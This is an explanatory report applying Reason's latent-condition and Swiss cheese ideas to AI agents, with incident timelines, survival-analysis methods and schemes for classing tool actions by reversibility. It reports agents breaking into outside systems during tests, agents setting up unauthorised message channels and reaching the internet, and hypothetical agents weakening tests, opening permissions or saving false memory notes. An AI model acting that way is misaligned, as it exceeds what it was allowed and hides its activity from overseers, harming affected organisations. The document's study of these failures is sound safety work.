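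AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US health research agency, gives the example of a nurse who programs a drug pump wrongly. The nurse's mistake is an active failure. The hospital's use of several types of pump, which makes such mistakes more likely, is a latent condition. Buying the second type may have been a sensible decision. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Reason changed his term from "latent errors" to "latent conditions" on the advice of the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, because a decision can create such a condition without being an error.

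Reason associated active failures with front-line staff, such as pilots and control room crews, and latent failures with designers, managers, regulators and maintenance workers. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew had made mistakes, but they were also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship nose-down that day.

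Reason used 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, in which the industry's institute had identified 387 root causes. He concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of these causes, and that most came from maintenance or from managers' decisions. His figure matches the share that the institute attributed to failures to follow procedures, so it seems to leave out operators' mistakes that the institute had classed as poor training or miscommunication. The true share may be higher, though probably still a minority, since design faults alone made up a third of the causes.

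### The Swiss cheese picture

In the best-known version of the theory, published in a medical journal, Reason (2000, *Human error*) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and attentive staff each form a slice, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

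Active failures make short-lived holes, while latent conditions make lasting ones, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Latent conditions also provoke active failures, for example by leaving staff tired or short of time. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He thought safety staff should concentrate on latent conditions because they can find these before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Reason (1997) similarly argues in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that most effective solutions are a matter for managers and regulators more than for psychologists, because they concern the conditions in which people work.

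The picture can make several weak defences look stronger than they are. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous settings. One dangerous setting in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same ones. This matters when AI reviewers check an AI agent's work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives the wrong answer.

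### What an agent can leave behind

The two kinds of failure can come from the same agent within a minute of each other.

| | Active failure | Latent condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Files** | The coding agent deletes live customer records | It leaves a file store open to outsiders |
| **Tests** | It submits a program that crashes at once | It weakens a test, so that a later fault passes unnoticed |
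| **Memory** | It gives the user a wrong answer | It saves a false note that the backups are working, and a later session relies on it |
| **Lending** | The lending agent pays a loan into the wrong account | It drops a payslip check from its own instructions, and fraudsters have yet to notice |

In human organizations, different people usually operate, build and maintain a system. A pilot can commit an active failure but rarely redesigns the aircraft. A coding agent does all three jobs, and Reason considered building and maintenance richer sources of latent conditions than operation. He noted that the largest category of human problems in nuclear plant operations was omission, or failing to do something necessary. A coding agent makes this kind of error when it opens a permission for a test and never closes it.

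Reason observed that many accidents start when operators disable a defence to do something that seems sensible at the time, as the agent did when it opened the store. The test plan at Chernobyl, for instance, required the crew to switch off the emergency core cooling. He also thought that managers tend to favour production over safety partly because news about production is fast and clear, while news about safety is intermittent and often deceptive until there has been a major accident. Outcome-based training has the same imbalance if the reward includes the passing test but not the open store.

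Agents also inherit latent conditions that people created. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. The problem is worse when an agent keeps a memory between sessions, because its later behaviour depends on stored notes, permissions and credentials. Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each stored item came from, what authority it carries and whether anyone can recover from it, so that people can question an old note before an agent acts on it.

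### From an open permission to a theft

The coding agent's open file store closely fits Reason's account once we include what happened between March and August. The dates are invented, as before.

| Date | Event | What an intruder could take |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent opens the store to get a test to run, and leaves it open | Made-up test data |
| 1 April | The company's monthly scan skips the store, because an administrator exempted everything labelled "test" | Made-up test data |
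| 14 May | An employee copies customer records into the store, assuming that it is private | Customer records |
| 11 August | An intruder's automated search finds the store, and the intruder copies the records | The records are gone |
| 20 August | An engineer looking into the theft finds the permission | |

The intruder needed the agent's change, the exemption and the copied records to get anything of value. The administrator's decision was not necessarily a mistake, since it probably spared the staff hundreds of pointless warnings.

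A reviewer who asked on 3 March what an outsider could steal would have received a correct and reassuring answer. The permission became dangerous ten weeks later, when someone unaware of it changed the store's contents. Better forecasting would hardly have helped. The reviewer could have objected only on the general principle that permissions should not stay open after the test that needs them.

The permission's effect delay is still zero, but the harm came 161 days later. If the employee had put the records elsewhere, the store might have stayed open for years without harming the company.

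### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Most evidence about latent conditions comes from industries much older than AI agents. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, kept a detailed record for one agent system, a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 further checks on its configuration and rules. Wu counted an incident if it reached the live system, went through a period when every automated indicator looked healthy, and ended with a full written investigation.

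Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Quirks of the environment** | 1, plus 6 lesser events | The live computer lacked a standard command, so a protective wrapper reported every tool as unavailable |
| **Wrong design assumptions** | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
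| **Errors swallowed or diluted** | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as a generic server error, two days running |
| **Fabrication** | 4 | A language model turned error messages into news |
| **Missed steps and blind instruments** | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu considers fabrication the class specific to language models. In one case, a nightly job was collecting ideas from about 290 notes when a malformed character caused a request to fail. The program wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, so they were stored as ideas. Another step then passed them to a language model to find themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

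According to Wu, nearly every incident had three layers. The trigger starts the incident, and here it was the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the error, in this case the shared channel. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. Here, no test or check flagged the error, and the digest read like any other. In Reason's terms, the amplifier and the concealer are latent conditions. Wu doesn't cite Reason but gives much the same advice. Fixing only the trigger is cosmetic because triggers are endless, while amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and belong to the system's owner. In this incident, one small change, sending error messages to a separate channel, broke the whole chain.

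Another incident looks like a textbook Swiss cheese accident. The gateway that carries all messages was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, even on the emergency channel. A monitoring program logged a warning but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working.

In some cases the flaw came from the agent or its memory. After handling an alert, the agent wrote a note that the task was complete and saved it under a filename that the software reserves for control instructions. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and the gateway removed such acknowledgements before sending replies. As a result, all of the user's messages went unanswered for 13 hours. In another incident, the system had stored an automatic alert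 in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model responded with invented instructions for changing the computer's privacy settings.

The silences in the record lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, backups to an external drive kept failing because the operating system denied access to scheduled jobs. The diagnostic tools also ran as scheduled jobs, so they were denied access too. They returned nothing, which the records showed as normal. Six explanations were rejected before the right one was found. A failed backup is a clear example of a latent condition because it does no damage until somebody needs the backup.

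How long a silence lasted depended on where the flaw was, and hardly on how complicated the code was. Ordinary bugs surfaced at the next test or run. The flaws that survived for weeks were in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's rules or the monitoring itself. Wu also found that 67 of the system's checks had for months been executing empty instructions and so passing automatically. This came to light when the operators deliberately broke something to test a new alarm and the alarm did not go off. Those months are hard to reconcile with 60 days as the longest silence, unless the checks were not counted as a separate incident.

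A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or an expected message hadn't come. The tests found almost none, partly because anything they caught never became a silent failure.

Wu also examined whether the audit, a daily run of configuration checks, could have prevented the first 15 incidents as it then stood. It could have prevented none of them, though it offered partial early warning in two. This figure has the same weakness as the one for the tests, because incidents were recorded only if the automated indicators stayed green, which excludes any flaw the audit caught in time. A more informative finding is that in 12 of the 15 cases the audit had never covered that kind of problem. Wu estimates that checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 cases, which suggests that audits are much better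 at stopping known failures than at finding new ones.

The study covers one system, with one human operator, on one computer. The operator was unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the output, so the 70% may not hold elsewhere. Wu calls the discovery shares qualitative. The operator classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's model, which had also helped to build the system, co-written the investigations and drafted the manuscript, and nobody independent classified them. Wu discloses all this and has published the 22 investigations so that others can check them. The study omits failures that were still silent in June, which may include those that stayed silent longest.

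In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and concluded that many do not cause obvious failures, because weak error handling and sparse logs hide the cause. Their sample included only problems that developers had already reported and fixed, so it can't show how long such faults last or how many remain.

### Reason's critics

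Hindsight can mislead people who look for latent conditions. After the theft, the agent's change, the administrator's exemption and the employee's copying all look like ignored warnings, and even the decision to rent a file store might look like one. Reason acknowledged this problem in 1990, writing that his comparison with disease would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, in relation to one particular accident.

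The sociologist Andrew Hopkins accepts that an accident has endlessly many "but-for" causes, events without which it wouldn't have happened. For example, an injured worker would have been unhurt if he had stayed at home. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) proposes to concentrate on the causes that somebody could have controlled. This shortens the list, but it doesn't show that the remaining causes matter. If nine out of ten companies that suffered a theft had exempted some stores from their scans, but so had nine out of ten companies without a theft, the comparison would give no reason to blame the exemptions. To find out which flaws are dangerous, someone has to count them before anything goes wrong, both in companies that later have accidents and in companies that don't.

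Operators can find open permissions in advance, because a program can list them at any time. They could presumably also have found most of the flaws behind Wu's 12 incidents outside the audit's scope, but they hadn't thought to look. Reason is confident that latent conditions can be found, but that doesn't mean anyone will think to look for them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who explains accidents as failures of control across a whole system, criticises the structure of the Swiss cheese model. Hopkins quotes her as regarding it as a reinvention of the 1930s domino model, in which each failure causes the next. Hopkins wrote his reply for a volume in Reason's honour, but Reason's own texts support him on this point. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one defence normally does no harm because the next one holds. Each failure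 is necessary for the accident but not sufficient to cause it.

Her worry about interactions is harder to dismiss. A row of slices suggests that every accident passes through defects in separate layers, but the reserved filename case had no obvious defect. The agent wrote a harmless note, the software followed its control file and the gateway removed an acknowledgement, all as designed. Wu concludes that none of the failing parts in these incidents was complex and that the trouble came from how they combined. Fifty-two small peculiarities can form 1,326 pairs, and an inspector who examines each peculiarity separately may find nothing wrong.

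Sidney Dekker, another critic whom Hopkins answers, also stresses that normal work by normal people can slowly turn into a disaster. Reason's theory allows for this. He describes accidents as unforeseen combinations of factors and says that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken. Hopkins grants that defences often depend on one another. The criticism therefore applies more to the drawing than to the theory. So does the complaint, reported in the medical article *Hot cheese*, that the model is too static, because Reason describes the holes as moving and only the drawing shows them as fixed. But many people know the theory only from the drawing, and a company that pictured its agent's safeguards as separate slices could easily miss a flaw that lies between them.

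Larouzee and Le Coze also defend the model, partly because high-risk industries have kept using it. But long use is better evidence that a model is convenient than that it identifies the right flaws. The most defensible part is Reason's practical advice to remove dormant flaws without waiting to learn what might trigger them.

### Waiting for a trigger

Some delayed effects appear by a known date. A pupil who never learned a method will need it on the day of the exam, and a bad loan goes wrong within its term. The harm from an open permission has no predictable date. If intruders have a 2% chance of finding the store each week, there is about a 10% chance that they find it within five weeks and about a 10% chance that they still haven't found it after 114 weeks. A company that had to record a single consequence delay for the agent's action would have to choose a number between about a month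 and more than two years.

A long quiet period doesn't lower the risk either. If the chance stays at 2% a week, a store that has been open for a year is as likely to attract an intruder next week as it was in its first week. The quiet year is some evidence that the chance is lower than the company thought, but circumstances can change suddenly, as they did when the employee copied in the customer records.

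The risk from unlikely triggers also adds up when an agent leaves many flaws behind. A flaw with a 0.1% chance per week of causing a loss would cause one about every 19 years on average. If an agent adds one such flaw every week and nobody removes any, there are 52 after a year, and the company can expect a loss about every 19 weeks. Removing half of the flaws halves the rate of losses, even if nobody knows which ones an intruder would have found.

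For a dormant flaw, then, the useful comparison is between how fast triggers arrive and how fast the company finds its own flaws. If both happen at random, at average rates of $\lambda$ and $\delta$ per week, the probability that the trigger comes first is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \delta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$ and equally infrequent checks, the intruder finds the open store before the company does in half of cases. If the company checks ten times as often, the figure falls to 9%. A weekly scan that never misses an open store would cut it to about 1%, because the average store would stay open for half a week. These gains depend on knowing what to scan for. If no check covers a kind of flaw, $\delta$ is close to zero and the trigger almost always comes first, unless somebody happens to notice odd output.

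## How long the effects of agents' actions have gone unnoticed

The theft from the open file store is fictional, but AI agents broke into several real systems in 2026, and the dates are public. Companies and reporters quote intervals with different end points. Some end at detection, when somebody has noticed the effect and traced it to the agent, and only these are consequence delays. Others end when the affected organisation hears of the effect or when it is made public.

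### Four incidents in 2026

All four incidents happened while developers were training or testing models.

| Incident | Consequence | To detection | To notification | To publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's tests**, from April | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | – | – | 30 July: 3 to 4 months |
| **Google's tests**, May | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies | – | – | September: 3 to 5 months |
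| **Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI)**, 19 June in Australia | A model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, but apparently no patient records | By 12 August: at most 54 days | 10 September: 83 days | 24 September: 97 days |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)**, 11 to 13 July | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data | 20 July: 9 days | 21 July: 10 days | 21 July: 10 days |

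The intervals for Anthropic and Google run to publication, so they only set an upper limit on the time to detection.

The Medicare dates come mostly from emails tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The agent got into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The interval is 83 days in either time zone. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 because it mixes a UTC date with an Australian one.

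OpenAI found the breach in Australia in mid-August, during a review of its earlier training and testing prompted by the Hugging Face attack, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The Australian government's own systems had not detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

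The length of this delay depends on who could act. OpenAI could restrict its model as soon as it understood what the model had done, which was by 12 August. Services Australia could fix the portal, but its staff first saw OpenAI's email about a month later, on 11 September, because OpenAI had sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

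Finding the intrusion didn't immediately establish what the agent had done. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The review also found activity at three other Australian bodies, including a crime statistics bureau, where a model obtained configuration details and logs, and a national health institute, where agents apparently retrieved only public material.

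Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the attack on its servers almost at once. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, starting on other systems on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tracing the attack to its source therefore took up nearly all of the nine-day delay, and faster detection at Hugging Face would have shortened it very little.

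The nine-day figure also depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between its agents to 12 May, 69 days before the company made the connection to Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled an outage on 5 July didn't know how significant that was. Their repairs happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI thus had a warning about six weeks before the attack, enough time to prevent it if the people in charge of the response had understood the warning.

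The incidents became public out of order. The July attack was disclosed first, then Anthropic's breaches from April, and the cases from May and June only in September. This misled people about which came first. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes Google's case from May as the first known one in which an AI system left a test and entered real systems, although Anthropic's breaches began in April.

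A larger collection gives similar intervals. The security company Manifold Security has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure, which includes any time a company spent fixing the weakness before disclosing it. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, which makes it hard to separate the time taken to find a problem from the time taken to announce it.

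Ordinary office work can produce delays of weeks too. In TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a coding assistant that needed one access token read a whole configuration file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, sending the production passwords in it to an outside AI service. It eventually recognised the leak and advised the engineer to replace the credentials. The case comes from NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in such stories, and it doesn't show how common they are.

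### Intruders and old flaws

Four incidents and a ledger are a small sample, but the security industry has much longer records of a similar delay. "Dwell time" is the number of days an intruder spends in a victim's systems before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security firm's own investigations, reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to a news summary on Fixed Intel, so detection has become roughly ten times faster in a decade.

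A median gives little information about the slowest cases. Mandiant (2026) explains the recent rise by pointing to some intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of a network that keep few records. Fixed Intel also mentions an increase in intrusions lasting one to six months.

The median may also understate how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed. Victims detected 52% of the intrusions themselves, and an outside party told them about another 34%. Many of the rest presumably learned of the intrusion from the attacker's ransom demand, whereas a coding agent that mistakenly leaves a permission open sends no such message.

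Some intrusions never appear in the figures for the year they began. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a consultancy that manages a fleet of routers was dealing with malware from a newly discovered attack when it found an unrelated backdoor on 49 of them. Somebody had been installing the backdoor in batches since September 2025, so the oldest copy had gone unnoticed for about 14 months. As with the Medicare portal, the problem was found while looking into something else.

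Flaws in a program's code usually last much longer than intruders do. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long security flaws had been present in large open-source projects before developers fixed them. The average was about four years, ranging from roughly two years for the browser Chromium to seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes approximately followed an exponential distribution, in which the share that lasts longer than $t$ years is

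$$e^{-t/4}$$

By this formula, about 8% of flaws last more than ten years and about one in 850 lasts more than 27.

AI has begun to find flaws that went unnoticed for more than a decade. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. People had written and reviewed both pieces of code long before AI agents existed. If such models had been available earlier, the flaws would have been found sooner.

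Better detection of this kind makes the statistics look worse at first. Suppose developers find 100 flaws a year with an average age of two years, and a new tool helps them find ten more, each 27 years old. The average age at discovery rises from 2 to about 4.3 years, even though no flaw stayed hidden longer than it would have without the tool.

Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws. Hackaday mentions ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework that the FBI had warned about. The owner of the open file store is therefore better off only if AI speeds up the owner's checks more than the intruders' searches.

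### Early gains and later costs of AI-written code

Code without security flaws can still cause harm by being hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but warnings from static analysis rose by about 30% and stayed higher. Static analysis uses a program to look for likely faults in code without running it. A measure of the code's complexity also rose, by about 41%.

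He and colleagues then estimated how these changes affected later work, and concluded that the extra warnings and complexity were a major cause of the slowdown. A company that judged the tool after one month would therefore have seen most of the benefit and little of the slowdown. It could have found the warnings immediately by running the analysis on the day the code was written. The slowdown, however, is a true effect delay, because complicated code creates no extra work until somebody has to change it.

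The projects that used Cursor chose to adopt it, so they may have differed from the others in ways that the comparison missed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoids this problem and gives a more favourable result. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI assistance, and the median time was about 31% lower for those who used AI. New participants then extended the resulting code without AI, and those given AI-assisted code were not significantly slower than those given code written without it.

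These findings are compatible if the harm comes more from how much code a project accumulates than from the quality of each piece. The experiment tested one feature and one extension, so it couldn't capture the effect of months of rapid additions. The study by He and colleagues could, but its projects used the AI tools of 2024 and 2025. Newer models may write simpler code or help developers cope with complicated code, but finding out will require observing projects for a similar length of time.

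### Why the slowest cases are missing

All of these figures describe delays that have ended. A company can record how long an error stayed hidden only after somebody finds it, so the average leaves out errors that are still hidden. This matters because the errors that take longest to surface are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose an agent makes two errors a month. One surfaces after one month and the other after 12, so the true average delay is 6.5 months. After 14 months of steady use, the company has found all the quick errors from the first 13 months but only the slow ones from the first two. Of the 15 errors it knows about, 13 are quick, or 87%. The average delay among them is

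$$\frac{13 \times 1 + 2 \times 12}{15} \approx 2.5 \text{ months}$$

which is less than half the true figure. The bias shrinks as the agent stays in use.

| Time in use | Quick errors found | Slow errors found | Share that are quick | Observed average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 months |
| 14 months | 13 | 2 | 87% | 2.5 months |
| 2 years | 23 | 12 | 66% | 4.8 months |
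| 5 years | 59 | 48 | 55% | 5.9 months |

In the first row, the company has no sign that slow errors exist. It might reasonably conclude from half a year of experience that all of the agent's errors surface within a month.

Waiting helps much less when the use of agents is growing. Suppose the number of errors doubles every four months along with the agent's workload. The slow errors that surface today were made a year ago, when the agent was making an eighth as many errors as it makes now. The quick ones were made last month, when it was making 84% as many. Quick errors therefore make up $0.84/(0.84+0.125)$, or about 87%, of the errors that surface, and this share stays the same however many years the company waits.

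The published figures on agents all come from short periods. Manifold's list, as it stood on 30 October 2026, could include an incident with a 70-day delay if it began at any time in a period of nearly 14 months. It could include an incident that took a year to become public only if that incident began in the first four months of that period. The true median delay is therefore probably longer than 70 days. The silent failures in Wu's study lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, but the system had been running for only about three months, so the study could not have found a failure that lasted much longer than three months.

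This cut-off affects dwell times less, because people were breaking into computers long before 2025, and an investigator that year could find an intrusion from any earlier year. Agents that can act on outside systems are too new for anyone to have found a ten-year-old error by one. Dwell times therefore give a better idea of how long the slowest cases can go unnoticed, even though people caused the intrusions.

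### Correcting the average

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends before all the patients have died. Averaging the survival times of those who have died would make the disease look faster than it is. Survival analysis avoids this by also using the patients who are still alive, each for as long as the researchers have followed them. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

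For an agent, $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated share of actions that still have no known error at age $t$. For each age $t_i$ when errors surface, $d_i$ is the number that surface at that age, and $n_i$ is the number of actions the company has followed to that age without finding an error earlier.

If the agent in the example takes 100 actions a month and 2% of them are errors, after 14 months it will have taken 1,400 actions and made 28 errors.

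| Age of the action | Followed to this age with no error so far | Errors surfacing | Share with no known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,300 | 13 | 99% |
| 12 months | 198 | 2 | 98% |

Only 200 actions are at least 12 months old, and two of those had already turned out to be quick errors. Two more errors among the remaining 198 are therefore as high a rate as 13 among 1,300. Quick and slow errors each make up 1% of actions, so half of the errors are slow and the average delay is 6.5 months, which is the correct figure.

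The method requires the date of every action, including those that seem fine, and the date each error surfaced. It also requires a reliable link from each error to the action that caused it, and a record of how long someone could still have noticed an error. If the company deletes its logs after six months and can't trace anything older, the estimate will include only errors that surfaced within six months of the action.

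A public list of incidents doesn't show how many actions turned out well. Statisticians studying AIDS in the 1980s had a similar gap in their data, because they knew the date of infection only for people who had already fallen ill. They could still correct for it by giving more weight to the slow cases. In the agent's records, an error with a one-month delay could have been made in any of 13 months and still have come to light, so it gets a weight of 1/13. An error with a 12-month delay could have been made in only two of those months, so it gets a weight of 1/2. The 13 quick errors then have a total weight of 1, as do the two slow ones, and the average delay is again 6.5 months. If the agent's workload had grown, the weights would have to reflect the number of actions in each month. For Manifold's list, that would require knowing how much companies used agents throughout 2025 and 2026.

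Neither correction removes the uncertainty that comes from having only a small number of slow errors. If two errors are found among about 200 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. With the rate of quick errors held at 1%, the average delay could be anywhere from a little over two months to nearly ten.

The calculation also assumes that old and new actions are alike. If the company replaces its model every two months, both slow errors came from the first of seven models, while the quick ones came from all seven. Later models may make more slow errors or none at all. The company also cannot use 14 months of records to learn anything about errors that take 15 months to surface, or to distinguish a sound action from an error that nobody will ever notice.

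To estimate how many errors have escaped notice, a company has to check actions that seem fine. It could have two teams independently audit the same old actions. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 5 are the same, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's errors. If it also found a quarter of all errors, there are about 60 in total, and neither team found about 30 of them.

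The true number is higher if the teams overlook the same kinds of error, which is likely when they have learned what to look for from past incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tuned the monitoring for its retrospective reviews to catch the types of behaviour seen in that incident. This made the reviews better at finding similar cases, but not necessarily at finding unfamiliar ones.

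## Sorting actions by time to effect and by whether they can be undone

A late discovery does little harm if someone can still undo the action. When a coding agent deletes a folder and nobody notices for ten days, the company can restore it as long as it keeps deleted files for 30 days. In 2026, several research groups published schemes that sort agents' actions by how fully people can reverse them. The three most detailed schemes contain almost nothing on how long an action stays reversible.

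### Five classes for 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools | Reviewer agreed |
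|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act without asking | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| **R1, restorable** | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| **R3, hard to recover** | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
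| **R4, irreversible** | Impossible, as with disclosure | Never act without approval | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

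An audit log that lists every change may meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

About 62% of the tools fall into R0, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) fall into R4. These counts are based on draft judgements about what the tools can do, not on how often agents use them.

The reviewer's rating matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools, or 50.7%. He chose a stricter class for 67 and a milder one for six. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, which make up only 9% of the registry. If the match rates in the table held throughout each class, his ratings would match the registry for about 74% of all its tools.

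Waghmare and Sufi caution against reading the 50.7% as an estimate of accuracy or as proof that the classes are unsound. The reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who would carry out the recovery. Even so, the reviewer moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a stricter class. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change things without asking first, so wrongly placing a tool there removes a check that the company would have wanted.

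### Four classes for revising a task, and twelve for finance

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from the case of a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. It divides actions into idempotent (I), reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X). Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Booking a ticket is compensable if it can be cancelled for a fee, and a settled payment is irreversible.

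An action meets the formal condition for class I if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file also meets this condition, so only the verbal definition, "no change to the world", identifies the harmless actions.

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of available tools in class I or R}}{\text{number of available tools}}$$

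They infer that a run of $n$ actions will on average contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that can't be undone for free. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, if two of an agent's eight tools are in K or X, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the predicted minimum is 25 such actions in a run of 100. But if the agent uses each of those two tools only once in the run, the actual number is two.

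The most detailed list of actions comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description of what an agent may do and the controls that contain it. The description includes a list of permitted and prohibited actions, drawn from twelve classes.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| **A1, A2** | Look up transactions; calculate a score | Not applicable |
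| **A3, A4** | Draft a memo for a person; recommend a decision | Fully reversible |
| **A5** | Write case notes, open a ticket | Reversible |
| **A6** | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| **A7** | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| **A8** | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partially reversible |
| **A9** | Release a payment | Irreversible |
| **A10** | File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
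| **A11** | Change permissions, deploy software | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| **A12** | Create further agents, pass on credentials | Amplifying |

The three schemes treat the coding agent's open file store differently. Zhai and colleagues would class opening a permission as reversible, because closing it is an exact inverse. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access rights in R3, and Hsu and colleagues put them in A11. The study assistant's worked solution would get a mild grade in every scheme, even though the pupil who copies it may fail an exam three months later. The solution changes no file or account, and in the finance list it would count as a draft for a person.

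A company can also score actions instead of sorting them into classes. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that searches for a way to reverse a proposed tool call and rates its reversibility from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets its full weight $w$, and a compensating step that loses something gets $w(1 - \text{loss})$. A third kind of reversal gets its full weight while a stated limit holds and zero otherwise. If the limit were a cancellation deadline, the score would drop to zero when the deadline passed.

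### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's developer API. Anthropic used its model Claude to assess how risky each call was, whether it was reversible and whether a person was involved, based on the call and the instructions and conversation before it. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person.

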